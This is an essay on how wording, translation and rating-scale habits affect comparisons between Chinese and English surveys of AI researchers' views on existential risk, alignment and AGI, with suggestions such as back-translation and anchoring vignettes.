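Wasil and Durgin used the term *shengcun fengxian*, or "survival risk", to search for Chinese statements about existential risk. *Shengcun* can also refer to making a living, so a question about AI and people's *shengcun* might make some respondents think of lost jobs. But the term is narrower than "existential risk" in one respect, because a respondent asked only about survival could reasonably leave out a permanent loss of human power, which AI Impacts' question also covers.

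The other common rendering of "existential risk", *cunzai fengxian*, is easier to misread in a questionnaire because *cunzai* is also the ordinary verb for "exist". Respondents would normally read 强人工智能存在风险 as "strong AI carries risks", which almost anyone could agree with.

Zeng and Sun published their report in English without the Chinese wording of the question. The report refers both to "existential risks to human" and to a risk to human existence, so the original question probably mentioned humanity's existence or survival. If so, the 68% of respondents probably agreed that strong AI carries a risk to human existence, not just risks in general.

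English speakers don't all understand the term the same way either. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that, in their comments, some of its respondents wrote about risks other than extinction.

### Loss of control and alignment

Chinese speakers use *shikong* for a skidding car, an angry crowd or a person who loses their temper. The word doesn't imply that control is gone for good, which may be why a Chinese official describing something worse spoke of "extreme" loss of control.

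In Zeng and Sun's survey, the most common worry was the "uncontrollability" of strong AI. One respondent who wrote this may have meant a trading program that crashes a market before anyone can stop it, and another a machine that nobody could ever switch off. AI Impacts' question about control covered only failures that cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

*Duiqi* originally meant lining things up, such as text on a page. Staff at Chinese technology companies also use it to mean getting colleagues to agree on a plan. In AI research it is the standard word for alignment, but an engineer may think first of training a chatbot to follow instructions and obey the content rules. Corvino and Li asked students to rank possible causes of human extinction, including misaligned AI. A student who took this to mean a chatbot that expresses unacceptable political opinions would have ranked it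 last, even if she feared that machines would seize power.

In one set of questions in the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues avoided this difficulty by describing the problem. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, then asked whether it pointed to an important problem. The problem was very important or among the most important in the field according to 54% of respondents. A summary like this is probably easier to translate reliably than a single term.

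### Strong AI and AGI

Zeng and Sun defined strong AI by what it can do, without mentioning consciousness or emotions. But some respondents who doubted that anyone could build it argued that machines can't have either, so they seem to have been thinking of a conscious machine.

The term "strong AI" may also suggest danger. A year before the survey, *人工智能风险研究* (王, 2020) described "strong AI risk" as the major AI risk of the future. If Zeng and Sun had asked about AGI instead, respondents who had read articles like this might have been less likely to say that it threatens humanity.

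The Chinese term for "AGI" is also ambiguous, because *tongyong* can simply mean "general-purpose", which already describes ChatGPT. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma write of "AGI represented by ChatGPT" and argue that it is impossible in principle. Tsinghua AIR's *大模型及其发展趋势* treats ChatGPT as a step towards "true" AGI, which may be ten or even twenty years away. If a surveyor asked whether AGI is dangerous, some respondents might think of today's chatbots and others of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

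The English term "AGI" is no clearer. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, rejects it as ambiguous. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define it in their questionnaire, so the 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable may have had quite different systems in mind.

Results can also change when someone reports them in another language. Around 90% of Zeng and Sun's respondents chose either "after 2120" or an earlier date for the arrival of strong AI, and 2050 was the most popular choice. Corvino and Li write that this 90% thought strong AI would not appear until after 2120. The mistake is easy to make, because in their English report Zeng and Sun write that these people selected "'after 2120' and before".

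### A yes or no against a percentage

Zeng and Sun's respondents were not necessarily more worried than AI Impacts'. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68.41% saw an existential risk in strong AI, while AI Impacts asked for probabilities and got a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who put the probability at 5%, or at only 0.1%, could truthfully have answered yes to Zeng and Sun's question.

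AI Impacts asked its respondents how probable an extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI was. Had it asked a yes-or-no question instead, the number answering yes would have depended heavily on the lowest probability they considered worth a yes. The table shows that number for different thresholds.

| Lowest probability that counts as a yes | Share of AI Impacts' respondents who would say yes |
|---|---|
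| Anything above zero | At least 64% |
| 5% | 57.8% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 25% | About 10% |

If Zeng and Sun's respondents said yes when they saw any chance above zero, they may have been no more worried than AI Impacts' respondents. If they said yes only when they put the chance at 10% or more, they were far more worried. Their answers don't show which threshold they used, so the 68% and the 5% need not conflict.

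A median is also easy to misread. According to Scientific American, the 2023 survey led to headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. On the version of the question most people received, half of respondents gave 5% or less, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

### The dispute over probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. They think AI Impacts treated its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think a single number hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement, and keeps researchers from describing the risk in their own terms.

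AI Impacts has two replies to the objection that experts have no basis for such forecasts. First, many people used to assume that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough guesses disprove that. Second, governments have to guess, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on what they expect it to do. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents that many of the questions were very uncertain and asked only for their "current best guesses".

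A second objection is that people may not mean the small percentages they give. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a tiny chance and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also knows of no other study that has found such a large effect.

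These replies are a fairly convincing defence of asking for probabilities. But comparing countries also requires people in both to use percentages in the same way, and nobody has tested this for Chinese and American AI researchers. Percentages caused some confusion even among authors at leading conferences. In 2023, 196 respondents said a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

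The open question that O'Donovan and colleagues preferred avoids percentages, but the researchers who sort the answers have to decide what each person meant. A surveyor could ask for a yes or no, then a probability, and then a description of the outcome the respondent had in mind.

### How surveyors can check their wording

Differences in wording can make survey results hard to compare even within one language. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of AI Impacts' questions in 2019, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that this limits how far the two sets of results can be compared.

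The best-known check on a survey in two languages is back-translation. One translator translates the question into Chinese, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. If "Does strong AI pose an existential risk?" came back as "Does strong AI carry risks?", the surveyor would know something was wrong. But "AI safety research" could come back unchanged even if every Chinese reader had understood it as security research.

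Trial interviews, in which a few people read a question and explain what they think it means, can reveal that kind of misunderstanding. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud as they took its survey. Grace and colleagues suspect from this testing that some people include physical work when considering the automation of an occupation but not when considering the automation of tasks. Such differences may help explain why respondents expected all occupations to be automated so much later than all tasks.

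| Survey | Language | Terms defined | Reported checks on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | Probably Chinese | Strong AI, AGI, superintelligence | None |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | English | HLMI, AI safety research | Trial interviews; several versions of some questions |
| Corvino and Li | Chinese | None reported | None, though they tried to phrase questions so that language would not affect the answers |
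| O’Donovan and colleagues | English | Not AGI or "open source" | None |

None of the four reports back-translation, and the only trial interviews were for an English questionnaire.

### How people use rating scales

Two people with the same opinion may choose different points on a scale. In 1995 Chen, Lee and Stevenson compared secondary-school students in Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States. The Taiwanese and Japanese students chose the midpoint of a seven-point scale more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the extremes most often, although the differences were small. Taiwanese teenagers thirty years ago are weak evidence about AI researchers in mainland China today, but the same habit would make Chinese respondents look less worried, and less enthusiastic, than Americans who felt the same.

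A habit of choosing the midpoint can explain only part of the low worry about extinction in Corvino and Li's poll. Only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could threaten humanity, and 18.97% were neutral or unsure. If everyone in the second group had agreed, the total would have been about 36%, still less than the 44% of Americans who told YouGov that extinction by AI was very or somewhat likely.

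The labels on a scale can matter more. Corvino and Li report that 50% of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, compared with 67% of American adults in a poll by Rethink Priorities. But the American figure includes everyone who chose "moderately likely", while another 17.51% of the students were neutral or unsure. If those students had chosen "moderately likely" on the American scale, the Chinese figure would have been 67.5%, and the gap would have disappeared.

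Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This probably had little effect on the students' answers, since most of them disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

When people use a rating scale differently, surveyors can correct for it with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent also rates. In a study published in 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues used vignettes when they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their governments did. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted out a party that had ruled for 71 years. But more than 40% of the Chinese said they had less say than an imaginary man who couldn't vote and felt that nobody in government cared about a problem he had.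 After King and colleagues used the vignette ratings to correct the answers, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

A survey on AI could describe an engineer who sees a 1% chance of extinction and rarely thinks about it, and another who sees a 20% chance and has changed jobs because of it. It would then ask respondents how worried each engineer is. If Chinese respondents called the first engineer "somewhat worried" and Americans called her "not worried", the surveyor would know that the two groups used the scale differently. The descriptions would also need careful translation.

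### Answering in English

AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues avoided translation by asking everyone in English. Chinese researchers who read English papers have probably learned "alignment" in its technical sense, so they may misunderstand an English question less often than a poorly translated Chinese one. But an open question is harder to answer in a second language, and a short answer such as "AI safety" gives little information about what the respondent fears.

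Answering in English may also make people from different countries look more alike. In 2005 the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing reported on a survey of students in 24 countries, some of whom answered in English and others in their own language. The answers differed considerably less between countries when students answered in English. If AI researchers do the same, the English-language surveys may understate how far Chinese and Western opinions differ.

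A surveyor could measure this by recruiting Chinese researchers who read both languages and randomly giving each one the Chinese or English version. Any large difference between the two groups' answers would come from the language. With 300 researchers, the experiment could detect only differences above about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but a mistranslation as serious as "strong AI carries risks" would probably produce a larger one.
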